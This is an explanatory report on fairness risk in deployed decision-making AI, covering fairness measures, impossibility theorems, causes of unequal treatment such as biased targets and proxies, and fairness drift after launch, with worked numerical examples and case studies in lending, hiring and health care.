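# Bias and Fairness Risk in Deployed AI Systems: Monitoring, Audits and Retraining

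## What is fairness risk, and how is it measured?

Fairness risk is the chance that an AI system in use treats groups unequally in a way that harms people or exposes its operator to legal, financial or reputational loss. Employers, banks, hospitals, tax offices and welfare agencies use AI systems to sort people, for example by ranking job applicants, estimating whether a borrower will repay, or choosing which benefit claims to inspect first. A model can be accurate on average and still serve some groups much worse than others. The study of fairness risk draws on statistics, discrimination law and moral philosophy, and much of it is older than machine learning. In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers in educational testing proposed fairness criteria close to today's, as Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan recount in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine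 learning.

These systems are meant to sort people, so a difference in results is not a problem by itself. The concern is about differences between protected groups, meaning people who share a trait, such as race, sex or age, on which the law forbids discrimination. *Relative notions of fairness*, another chapter of the textbook by Barocas and colleagues, uses left-handedness to explain why such traits have special status. If only one employer rejected left-handed applicants, the decision would be arbitrary, but few people would care much beyond that. If left-handed people lost opportunities in every part of life, handedness would begin to fix their standing in society, as race and sex have done, and would deserve the same concern.

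A system that harms people often causes losses for its operator too. A lender that refuses reliable borrowers from one group denies them credit and forgoes their interest payments. But an agency can burden claimants for years at no cost to itself if nobody measures the pattern, and an employer can face an expensive lawsuit over a hiring gap that turns out to have a good explanation. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US employment discrimination law, warns in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that automated job screens can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. Such an employer may have harmed someone and also has no defence ready.

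### From a score to a decision

A bank that makes consumer loans may use a model to help decide which applicants to lend to. The model's inputs are facts about an applicant, such as income, debts and payment history. The model uses them to compute a score, which in this case estimates the probability that the applicant will repay. The bank picks a threshold and lends to applicants who score above it. Months or years later, it learns the outcome, which is whether the borrower repaid or fell behind.

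The threshold depends on what mistakes cost. Barocas and colleagues suppose, for illustration, that a bad loan loses six times what a good loan earns. On that assumption, lending pays only when the chance of repayment exceeds six in seven, or about 86%. A bank that recovered more from bad loans could set a lower threshold and accept more applicants without any change in their scores. Whether a score is fair is therefore a separate question from whether a decision based on it is fair. Some uses have no fixed threshold, because a judge or doctor weighs the score with other information. Most research has nonetheless concentrated on decisions made at a fixed threshold, according to *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023).

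The outcome needs a definition too. In the US Federal Reserve data that Barocas and colleagues analyse, "default" means that a person fell 90 days or more behind on at least one account, or acquired a public record item or a new collection account. Outcomes in hiring are harder to define. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO (2023), gives the example of software meant to identify a "good employee" when the available records hold only indirect signs, such as performance reviews and sales. Any measure that counts "qualified" people depends on how somebody chose to define the word.

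### Unequal treatment and unequal effect

In US law, disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a trait, as when an employer marks women down because they are women. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral rule can be unlawful because of its unequal effect. For example, an employer that requires a certain accounting credential from every applicant shuts out more women if men hold the credential more often.

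Removing a protected trait from a model's inputs does not guarantee equal treatment, because other inputs can act as proxies, which carry information about the trait without naming it. An employer might deliberately use first names as a proxy for sex, which Barocas and colleagues consider morally no better than using sex directly. A model can also pick up proxies that nobody intended.

An unequal effect calls for a justification but does not prove wrongdoing. The regulations of the EEOC (2024) focus on adverse impact, a gap in selection rates that is large and statistically reliable enough to call for scrutiny. They treat a selection procedure with an adverse impact by race, sex or ethnic group as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, for instance with data showing that test scores predict job performance. If two procedures serve the employer about equally well, the employer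 should use the one with the smaller adverse impact. These rules are part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies published in the Federal Register (1978) on the principle that a practice with an adverse impact is illegal unless business necessity justifies it. The Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that the guidelines are unconstitutional, and the EEOC, according to the National Law Review, plans to rescind them.

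Equal effects can also hide unequal treatment. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a model that favours a group on one input and penalises it on another, so the two biases cancel out in the totals while individuals still face different rules. Barocas and colleagues imagine a company that hires from two groups at the same rate, but chooses carefully from one and carelessly from the other. The people hired carelessly then perform worse, leaving the company with a track record that seems to count against their group.

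### The measures, with one worked example

The simplest measure requires only a record of decisions. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive the favourable decision. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. The other common measures also require data on who was qualified, which are hard to get in practice. For example, a bank can't observe whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan.

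Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for a job, and we know which of them are qualified. Group A has 500 qualified applicants and group B has 300. The base rate, the share of a group that truly has the outcome the model predicts, is 50% for group A and 30% for group B. In each group, the model selects 80% of the qualified applicants and mistakenly selects 20% of the unqualified ones.

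| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 300 |
| Qualified and selected | 400 | 240 |
| Unqualified and selected | 100 | 140 |
| All selected | 500 | 380 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 38% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Precision | 80% | 63% |

Group B's impact ratio is 38 divided by 50, or 0.76. The model therefore fails the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in the US EEOC's guidelines under which a ratio below 0.8 calls for scrutiny as likely evidence of adverse impact.

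The four-fifths rule has never been a strict cut-off. Under the EEOC's text, a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. If an employer hires five of ten applicants from one group and three of ten from another, the ratio is 0.6, and one more hire from the second group raises it to 0.8. With 100,000 applicants in each group and selection rates of 50% and 45%, the ratio is 0.9, which passes, although 5,000 fewer people were selected from the second group. Ferrara criticises fixed cut-offs for raising false alarms about small groups and missing real disparities in large ones, and auditors therefore pair the ratio with significance tests. The ratio also depends heavily on which outcome is counted. A bank that approves 98% of one group and 90% of another has an impact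 ratio of 0.92 for approvals, but it refuses the second group five times as often.

The true positive rate is the share of truly positive cases, here the qualified applicants, that the model marks positive. The false positive rate is the share of truly negative cases that it marks positive. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, gave the name "equalized odds" to the condition that both rates match across groups. Their idea was that a decision may vary with group membership only so far as the true outcome does, and that a model which works well only for the majority should not pass. (In hiring a "positive" is good news for the applicant. In fraud detection or criminal justice it usually means that the model has flagged someone as a risk, so a false positive is an innocent person under suspicion. The switch causes a lot of confusion.)

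The model in the example satisfies equalized odds exactly and still fails the four-fifths test. Its error rates are the same for both groups, so the whole difference in selection comes from the base rates. A more accurate model would not raise the impact ratio. A perfect one would select the 500 qualified people in group A and the 300 in group B, and the ratio would drop to 0.6.

Precision, also called positive predictive value, is the share of selected people who are qualified. In this example, 400 of the 500 people selected from group A are qualified, compared with 240 of the 380 from group B. An employer who later reviewed these hires would find that 20% of those from group A and 37% of those from group B were unqualified, even though the model's error rates were the same for both groups.

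Calibration concerns the score before anyone applies a threshold. A model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs, so about 70% of applicants with a score of 70% should turn out to be qualified. Calibration by group requires this within each group. Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a calibrated score can still produce unequal precision once a threshold turns it into decisions. Suppose that, above the threshold, one group has 200 people with a score of 90% and 100 with a score of 60%, while the other has 100 at 90% and 200 at 60%. If the scores are calibrated in both groups, 80% of those above the threshold in the first group will be qualified, compared with 70% in the second.

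A fairness gap is the difference between two groups on the chosen measure. In the example, the gap is 12 percentage points on selection rate, about 17 on precision and zero on both error rates.

### Why the measures conflict

The conflict in the example is a matter of arithmetic. In a group of N people with base rate p, a model with true positive rate TPR and false positive rate FPR correctly selects TPR × p × N people and wrongly selects FPR × (1 − p) × N. If its precision is PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong selections for each correct one. Therefore

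FPR × (1 − p) / (TPR × p) = (1 − PPV) / PPV

and, after rearranging,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

Chouldechova published this identity with the false negative rate (1 − TPR) in place of the true positive rate. If two groups have the same precision and true positive rate, the last two factors on the right are equal for both groups. If their base rates differ, p/(1 − p) differs, so their false positive rates must differ.

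To raise group B's precision to 80% while still selecting 80% of its qualified members, the model would have to cut group B's false positive rate from 20% to 8.6%, accepting 60 unqualified people instead of 140. The groups' error rates would then no longer match. Group B's selection rate would also fall to 30%, and the impact ratio to 0.6. Keeping the false positive rate at 20% and raising the true positive rate instead is impossible, because the model would have to select 187% of the qualified people.

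The conflict disappears only in narrow cases, such as when the groups have equal base rates or the model makes no false positives. A model with no false positives has 100% precision in every group, and Barocas and colleagues prove in *Classification* that the conflict arises only when the false positive rate is above zero. Even without false positives, if base rates differ, rejected people in one group are more likely to be qualified than those in the other, unless the model also finds everyone who qualifies. With a true positive rate of 80%, for example, 17% of the people rejected from group A would be qualified, compared with 8% from group B.

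This arithmetic was behind a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores the risk that a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labelled high-risk. Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that high-risk labels were correct about equally often for both groups. Chouldechova analysed 6,150 defendants from Broward County and found evidence for both claims. The recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Given these rates, the identity implies that at any threshold where precision is equal, the ratio of the false positive rate to the true positive rate must be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

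This explains the gap but does not justify it. Suppose courts give a harsher penalty to everyone labeled high-risk. Chouldechova showed that, among defendants who would not reoffend, the expected difference in penalty between groups is then the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the label adds a year in prison and the rates differ by 20 percentage points, non-reoffenders in the group with the higher rate serve about ten weeks more on average than those in the other group.

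Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion result about scores, with no threshold involved. They required calibration within each group, the same average score for qualified people in both groups, and the same average score for unqualified people in both. The reasoning is short. Call the average score of the qualified y and that of the unqualified x. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, which rearranges to

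(1 − p) × x = p × (1 − y).

Two groups with different base rates p can have the same x and y only if x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can approximately meet all three conditions only if prediction is approximately perfect or the base rates are approximately equal. A panel of human assessors would face the same limit. Later work, such as Benger and Ligett's *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, takes the incompatibility as known and studies relaxed versions of the criteria.

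Barocas and colleagues note that the impossibility theorems do not rule out combining a calibrated score with decisions whose error rates are equal across groups. A bank can do this by keeping the calibrated score and setting a different threshold for each group, with some randomisation where necessary. However, two applicants with the same score may then get different decisions because of their group, which is plainly unequal treatment.

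### What each measure takes people to be owed

An operator generally cannot satisfy every measure of equality at once, so its choice reflects a view of what it owes people. Equal selection rates fit the view that groups have the same ability and ambition on average, so that a gap in who gets the jobs points to chances denied earlier in life. The objection is that this measure ignores who is qualified today. Calibration fits the view that the same evidence should get the same response. Without it, Kleinberg and colleagues observe, a decision-maker has an incentive to read the same score differently for different groups. But calibration is a weak guarantee, because a model that predicts well for one group and gives everyone in the other that group's average is perfectly calibrated, even if many people in the second group are reliable. Equal precision has a similar appeal, because selection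 is then equally good evidence of merit in every group, but it is little help in judging how the model treats qualified people it turns away. Equal error rates take those people into account. They fit the view that people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group, and that no group should bear more than its share of the mistakes. Critics reply that when base rates differ, even the best possible predictor generally has unequal error rates, and levelling them makes predictions worse for somebody. The argument for equal error rates seems strongest where mistakes do serious damage and past injustice partly explains the base rates. It fails if the recorded outcome is a poor guide to merit, because there is then no benefit in matching errors measured against that outcome.

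How a lender sets its loan thresholds affects both who gets loans and how much the lender earns. Barocas and colleagues compared several methods using Federal Reserve credit data on 174,047 people, assuming that a bad loan costs six times what a good one earns. When the lender set each group's threshold to maximise profit, Asian borrowers who would have repaid were twice as likely to get a loan as Black borrowers who would have repaid. When acceptance rates were equal, the false positive rate for Black applicants was more than three times that for Asian applicants, meaning that a much larger share of the Black applicants who would fall behind got loans. The lender earned more with a single threshold for everyone than with equal error rates, and more with equal error rates than with equal acceptance rates.

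The ICO advises organisations to record which measure they chose and why, and warns that no such metric can establish that a system is fair. One reason is that all of these measures cover only the people who applied. If a discouraging advertisement kept a random half of group B from applying, the model in the worked example would select 190 people from the group instead of 380, but the group's selection rate, error rates, precision and calibration would not change.

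## How do deployed systems come to treat groups unequally?

The same fairness gap can have several causes, and the remedy depends on the cause. A bank that builds a lending model decides what to predict, gathers records of past borrowers, chooses the inputs and sets a threshold. Its staff then follow the model's output or overrule it, and other companies' behaviour affects who applies. Unequal treatment can enter at any of these points, and often at more than one.

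### The wrong target

A model learns to predict an outcome its developers choose, called the target or label. The target is often a stand-in for something harder to record, such as whether someone is a "good employee". If the stand-in tracks the real thing better for one group than for another, even a model that predicts the stand-in very accurately will treat the groups unequally.

The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to find patients for high-risk care management programmes, which offer people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million Americans a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. They had its inputs, its target and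 the patients' later health records, which outsiders rarely get to see for a commercial product. At this hospital, a score above the 97th percentile put a patient forward for the programme automatically, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider the programme.

The algorithm did not use race. It used a year of insurance claims to predict the cost of each patient's care in the following year, on the assumption that the most expensive patients need the most help. It predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, care in the following year cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients at the 97th percentile had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients with the same score. An auditor who checked the score only against cost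 would have passed it, even though it was badly miscalibrated by race for health.

The mismatch arose because the health system spent less on Black patients. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of insurance cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues point to other possible reasons, including transport problems, inflexible jobs, distrust of the health system and doctors' prejudices, but they did not measure how much each contributes.

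To estimate how many patients were affected, they simulated a ranking without the health gap by replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of patients above that percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Later writers often misreport these figures. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) both give 46.5% as the result of replacing cost with a measure of illness. The simulation left the target unchanged and swapped patients according to their actual health during the year, which no model could have known in advance.

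Obermeyer and colleagues tested other targets in a separate experiment. They trained three new models in the same way, again without using race, and checked them on a held-out third of the data. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| What the model predicted | Black share of the top 3% of scores | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
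|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a hospital that runs the programme partly to save money.

The manufacturer then repeated the main analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, the company tested a version of the model that changed only the target, to one that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758. This test used existing records, and the new target was not yet in use when the paper appeared.

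Recorded diagnoses have a similar weakness to cost as a prediction target, because they miss people who are ill but undiagnosed. Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Is Not the Disease*, studied this in UK Biobank, a research project that tested every participant's blood at enrolment, whether or not a doctor had asked for it. They trained some models on recorded diagnoses and others on the blood results, then used both to choose which undiagnosed people to test. For diabetes, the model trained on diagnoses found 32% of the undiagnosed non-white participants whose blood sugar was in the diabetic range, while the model trained on blood results found 89%. Among white participants, the share found was the same for both models.

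The improvement is less impressive than it sounds because the second model selected 74% of all undiagnosed non-white participants for testing, and only about 3% of those selected had a diabetic-range result. Some of the difference may also come from the blood marker, which can read higher in South Asian and Black people at the same underlying sugar level. Anaemia showed the opposite pattern. Non-white participants with the condition were more likely than white ones to have it on record, so missing diagnoses do not always disadvantage minorities.

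### Distorted and sparse records

Even with a sensible target, the training records can be wrong about some groups. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) describes a 1980s program that a hospital built to speed up medical school admissions. Because the program drew on past admissions decisions, it turned old prejudices against women and racial minorities into a formal rule. Instruments can also distort records. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, vary in accuracy across racial groups, according to *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*. A model that uses their readings takes in an error that was there before its developers built it. Language models also absorb prejudices from their training text.

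Sparse records can also lead to unequal treatment. When a model is trained to minimise its average error, mistakes about a small group have little effect on that average. Suppose an employer has records on 950 past employees from group A and 50 from group B. Gaps in a CV predict poor performance in group A but are unrelated to performance in group B. A rule that penalises gaps works for 95% of the records, so the model will probably apply it to everyone, unless it can tell the groups apart and has enough data on group B to learn the exception.

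*Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* reports that the heart-risk score from the Framingham Heart Study predicted well for white populations of European descent but overestimated risk for other groups, and traces the problem to a dataset that left those groups out. Records can also be plentiful but uninformative. In *Fairness Drift*, Liu (2026) cites work by Blattner and Nelson that attributes disparities in US credit scores to noisier data on minority and low-income borrowers.

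More data on the neglected group would help in the CV example, but it would not have helped with the admissions program, which would have learned the same prejudices more precisely.

### Proxies

Developers often try to prevent discrimination by deleting the protected trait from the inputs, an approach called "fairness through unawareness". An example shows why it fails. Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B applied to a company. They were equally qualified, but prejudiced managers hired 50% of group A and 30% of group B. The company trains a model on those decisions, deleting the column for each person's group but keeping the one for where they live. 80% of group A live in the north of the city, and 80% of group B live in the south.

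| | Applicants from A | Applicants from B | Hired from A | Hired from B | Hiring rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 800 | 200 | 400 | 60 | 46% |
| South | 200 | 800 | 100 | 240 | 34% |

The model gives northern applicants a score of 46% and southern applicants 34%. Where people live is unrelated to their ability and helps the model predict the managers' decisions only because it correlates with group membership. If the company interviews everyone who scores above 40%, it will interview 80% of group A and 20% of group B. The impact ratio is 0.25, compared with 0.6 under the prejudiced managers. The threshold turns a modest difference in scores into an almost complete separation by district, which also excludes the members of group A who live in the south.

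Deleting the district might not solve the problem, because a model with many inputs can often infer the same information from schools, employers and shopping habits. Many proxies also carry information that the company has good reason to use. Ferrara notes that a trait such as sex can be correlated with education, which may be relevant to the job.

Proxies do particular damage when a model is trained to predict the wrong outcome. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) give the hypothetical example of two people with identical arrest records, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If neighbourhood has little effect on who commits crimes, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because it takes fewer to build up the same record there. But the person is also more likely to be arrested again, so a model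 that predicts arrests will use the neighbourhood to raise their score even though their true risk of offending is lower. More generally, the paper proves for a broad class of models that dropping an input improves predictions of the true outcome if, with the other inputs held fixed, its correlations with the recorded and true outcomes have opposite signs.

They also tried this on the synthetic data that Obermeyer and colleagues released to protect patients' privacy. Both of their models predicted cost. At every programme size they tested, the one that left out past costs and demographic details found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic conditions, and it enrolled more Black patients.

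In one case, removing race from an algorithm hurt the group the removal was meant to protect. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* examines a risk algorithm that uses family history of disease, which was less completely reported for Black participants. The version without race underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race raised their share of the top half of risk scores from 66.1% to 74.4%, which could give more of them access to screening.

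These findings are compatible. Access to group membership lets a model correct for an input that is less reliable for one group, as long as the target is sound. If the target is biased, that access helps the model reproduce the bias.

### A threshold or use the model was not built for

A score that works for one purpose or population may fail for another. The SCORE2 algorithm estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Its developers divided Europe into four regions and calibrated the algorithm to the average risk in each, but a region's average can be wrong for many of the people in it. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* cites analyses from the Netherlands in which SCORE2 performed worse for poorer people and people of non-Dutch origin. The Dutch researchers advised doctors to supplement the score with their own judgement for these patients.

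When a risk score is wrong for one group, the treatment threshold determines which patients the error affects. Suppose a score understates a group's risk by a third, and doctors offer treatment to anyone who scores 10% or more. A patient from that group whose true risk is 12% scores 8% and goes untreated. With a threshold of 5%, that patient would be treated, but one whose true risk is 6% would score 4% and miss out. A hospital that adopts an existing score but changes the threshold therefore can't rely on the original fairness tests. Those tests also go out of date as the population changes.

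### People who act on the output

Staff can create a disparity that is not in the model's scores. Suppose a model flags 100 benefit claimants from each of two groups for a fraud check. If caseworkers clear 30 people from the first group without investigating them, but only 10 from the second, then 70 people from the first group and 90 from the second are investigated. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* warns against relying too heavily on a model's predictions and against ignoring its alerts for certain groups, either of which could have this effect in medicine.

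Many organisations rely on human review to catch a model's mistakes. The doctors in the care-management study were well placed to do this because they saw information from each patient's records as well as the score. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled in the programme. Choosing patients at random at each score level would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health at each level would have made it 26.9%. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but the difference between 19.2% and 18.3% could easily be chance (p = 0.83). Enrolment also depended on eligibility rules and on which clinic a patient attended, so the doctors were not solely responsible for the shortfall from 26.9%.

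Unequal adoption can also undo an algorithm's benefit. Liu describes a study by Zhang and colleagues of a pricing algorithm that Airbnb offered to its hosts. The revenue gap between white and Black hosts shrank among those who adopted the algorithm but grew among hosts overall, because Black hosts were less likely to adopt it.

### The market around the system

Some disparities depend on what other companies do. In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2018) ran a Facebook advertisement in 191 countries for information about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They asked Facebook to show it to men and women over 18, but over 20% more men than women saw it. The gap was widest among people aged 35 to 44, with Facebook showing the advertisement to men 45% more often than to women.

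Women who saw this advertisement clicked on it more often than men did (0.167% against 0.131%), which is evidence against the idea that the algorithm had learned that women ignore such advertisements. Women were also at least as active as men on Facebook. Lambrecht and Tucker then checked whether the algorithm had picked up local prejudice, and found no link between the gap and women's education, employment or legal equality in each country. This last check is fairly weak, because their equality index covered only 42 countries and they grouped countries with no data with those that scored low.

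The researchers think the careers site's advertisement reached fewer women than men because of price. When someone opens a page, advertisers compete for the space in an automatic auction. Women, especially younger women, cost more to reach, probably because they make many household purchases and retailers bid heavily for their attention. At one online retailer, women who clicked on an advertisement were more likely than men to buy something. The careers site offered the same maximum price for a click from anyone, initially 20 cents, so it would have lost more auctions for women. The evidence is indirect, because Facebook does not disclose rival bids, but similar campaigns on three other platforms also reached more men.

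In this account, fewer women could see the advertisement without anyone intending it. Lambrecht and Tucker argue that publishing the algorithm's code would not have exposed the problem, since a reader would have found only a routine for keeping advertisers' costs down. They tried the obvious remedy of buying separate campaigns for men and women, but the platform rejected the advertisement because US law forbids aiming job advertisements at one sex.

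An error can spread widely when many organizations buy the same system. For example, employers that use the same screening tool may all reject the same people. A system's decisions can also shape the data that later models learn from.

### Comparisons with human decisions

None of this shows that people would have been fairer, and several studies have found smaller disparities after an algorithm replaced human judgement. The evidence on lending is more mixed. *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) compared the mortgage rates that US lenders charged borrowers of equivalent risk. Black and Latino borrowers paid higher rates, which cost them over $450 million a year in total. For loans backed by the government-sponsored mortgage companies, the gap was about the same at "fintech" lenders, which rely heavily on online applications and automated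 decisions, as at other lenders. For loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, it was smaller at fintech lenders in some periods. Liu's summary of the study, that algorithmic lenders discriminate "substantially less" than face-to-face lenders, overstates the published findings. The two kinds of lender may also differ in ways unrelated to algorithms.

Liu also reviews studies that come closer to comparing an algorithm with the people it replaced. Howell and colleagues found that automating loan processing raised lending to Black-owned firms, especially where lenders had been most hostile to them. Fu, Huang and Singh found that a machine-learning lender was less biased against disadvantaged borrowers than crowd investors were, but still had some bias.

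Liu's own study examines property tax in Cook County, Illinois, where the assessor had long overvalued cheaper homes relative to expensive ones, so owners of cheaper homes paid more than their share. The old process combined simple statistical models with undocumented manual adjustments. In 2021 the county introduced a machine-learning model with richer data in Chicago, while the suburbs kept their existing valuations for another year or two. Using the suburbs as a comparison, Liu estimates that the reform removed about half of the relative overvaluation, which might lower the tax bill on a $200,000 home by about $660 a year. The reform also included a correction designed to stop the overvaluation of cheaper homes, so the new model may not account for all of the improvement. The suburbs saw no such improvement when they got the same system, partly because the northern suburbs' old valuations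 were already fairly accurate and house prices in the southern suburbs had shifted.

The favourable studies compare an algorithm with the process it replaced, or with other lenders. The critical ones usually compare the groups with each other, for example by checking whether equally sick patients get the same score. An algorithm can do well on the first comparison and badly on the second. Obermeyer and colleagues did not study how hospitals chose patients before they had risk scores, so the cost-based algorithm may have been an improvement. But it missed many Black patients whom a model trained to predict illness would have identified from the same records.

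## Why can a fair model become unfair after launch?

A bank can test a lending model thoroughly, find no worrying fairness gap, and have a large one two years later without changing anything. Fairness drift is a change in a fairness gap after deployment, whether or not the model changes. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) used the term for performance that changes by different amounts in different groups. The broader definition used here also covers gaps in selection rates, and gaps that shrink. Updating a model can also cause drift, as *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) found among US veterans having surgery.

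### What changes after launch

One source of drift is a change in who gets scored. Vanderbilt University Medical Center uses a model to flag patients at risk of suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt. During its first year, about 19 patients had to be screened for each one who went on to have such an episode within 30 days. In February 2021 the hospital began applying the model to a much broader group of patients, and the number rose to 136. Among the original kind of patient it stayed at about 22. The average changed because the model was scoring a different population, not because it had got worse for the patients it already served. An expansion like this can also change a fairness gap if it brings in more people from one group than another.

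Base rates can also change. Layoffs in an industry that employs many people from one group may lower that group's repayment rate without affecting other groups' rates. The same layoffs can change the link between inputs and outcomes. A gap in employment may once have signaled an unreliable borrower, but after the layoffs many reliable people have one. A model that learned the old link will now reject more of them, so the group's true positive rate falls.

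Lists of the types of drift usually cover only changes in inputs, in base rates and in the link between inputs and outcomes. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (Shivogo, 2025) gives such a list for lending. Liu adds changes in the market being scored. Some systems set values that stay in force for years, such as the value of a home for tax purposes. If prices rise faster in some neighbourhoods than in others, the homes there become undervalued relative to the rest. A recession could cause all of these changes at once.

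### When base rates change

Only some fairness measures still hold when base rates change. In *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) prove which ones do, assuming that the distribution of inputs stays the same among people in the same group with the same true outcome. For example, a disease might become more common in one group while the patients who have it show the same symptoms as before.

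Under this assumption, equal error rates survive. If qualified applicants from group B look the same as they did at launch, an unchanged model selects the same share of them, so the true positive rate holds. The same reasoning applies to unqualified applicants and the false positive rate. The selection rate, however, mixes the two kinds of applicant in proportion to the base rate p:

selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR.

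The hiring model from the first section selects 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones. Suppose that at launch groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 500 are qualified. Later, group B's base rate falls to 30% and group A's does not change.

| Group B | At launch | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| Qualified and selected | 400 | 240 |
| Unqualified and selected | 100 | 140 |
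| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 38% |
| Precision | 80% | 63% |
| Impact ratio | 1.0 | 0.76 |

The model passed the four-fifths rule at launch and now fails it, although nobody has changed the model. With these error rates, each one-point drop in the base rate lowers the selection rate by 0.6 points, so the impact ratio drops below 0.8 once fewer than a third of group B's applicants are qualified. Precision falls faster as the base rate gets lower. It fell 17 points when the base rate dropped from 50% to 30%, and would fall another 32 if the base rate dropped to 10%. Calibration also gets worse. If the scores were calibrated at launch, a group B applicant with a score of 50% now has only a 30% chance of being qualified.

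Asiaee and Aryan also prove that a useful model can rarely keep selection rates equal through such a change. It can do so only if

change in p for A × (TPR − FPR for A) = change in p for B × (TPR − FPR for B).

When the groups have the same error rates, both base rates must therefore move by the same number of percentage points. (The paper also remarks that selection rates stay equal if both base rates change in the same proportion, which is not true in general. Suppose group A has a base rate of 60%, a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 20%, while group B has 40%, 80% and 30%. Both selection rates are 50%, but halving both base rates makes them 35% and 40%.)

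In the paper's experiments on artificial data, the gap in error rates stayed near 3 percentage points however far the base rates moved, while the gap in selection rates grew from almost nothing to over 20 points. Asiaee and Aryan constructed these shifts to satisfy their assumption, and did the same with real datasets, so the experiments confirm the algebra but give little evidence of how often real changes satisfy that assumption. Resetting the thresholds brought selection rates back together but widened the gap in error rates from about 3 points to 15.

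The assumption can easily fail. Suppose the applicants stay exactly the same, but a new law requires a licence for the job, and 200 of group B's 500 qualified applicants lack one. Group B's base rate again falls to 30%. If the model still selects 80% of those 200 people, group B's selection rate stays at 50% and the impact ratio at 1.0, but the false positive rate rises from 20% to 37% because 160 of the people selected no longer count as qualified. This reverses the theorem's pattern. An operator needs to know why a base rate fell to tell which measures to distrust. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) makes a related criticism of earlier work on changing data and tries to provide guarantees that hold for any mix of groups.

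A falling impact ratio also does not always mean that a group is losing out. If the employer in the example ran a recruiting drive that brought in 1,000 more applicants from group B, 100 of them qualified, the model would select 760 people from the group instead of 500, but the impact ratio would fall to 0.76. Under the EEOC's guidelines, a large gap may not count as adverse impact if special recruiting has made the pool of minority or female candidates atypical.

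### One valuation system in three housing markets

Liu's study of property tax in Cook County examines drift caused by the housing market. The county revalues a third of its territory each year and keeps those values until the area's next turn. It therefore introduced its new machine-learning system in Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern suburbs in 2023, so Liu could observe the same system, run by the same office, in three different housing markets.

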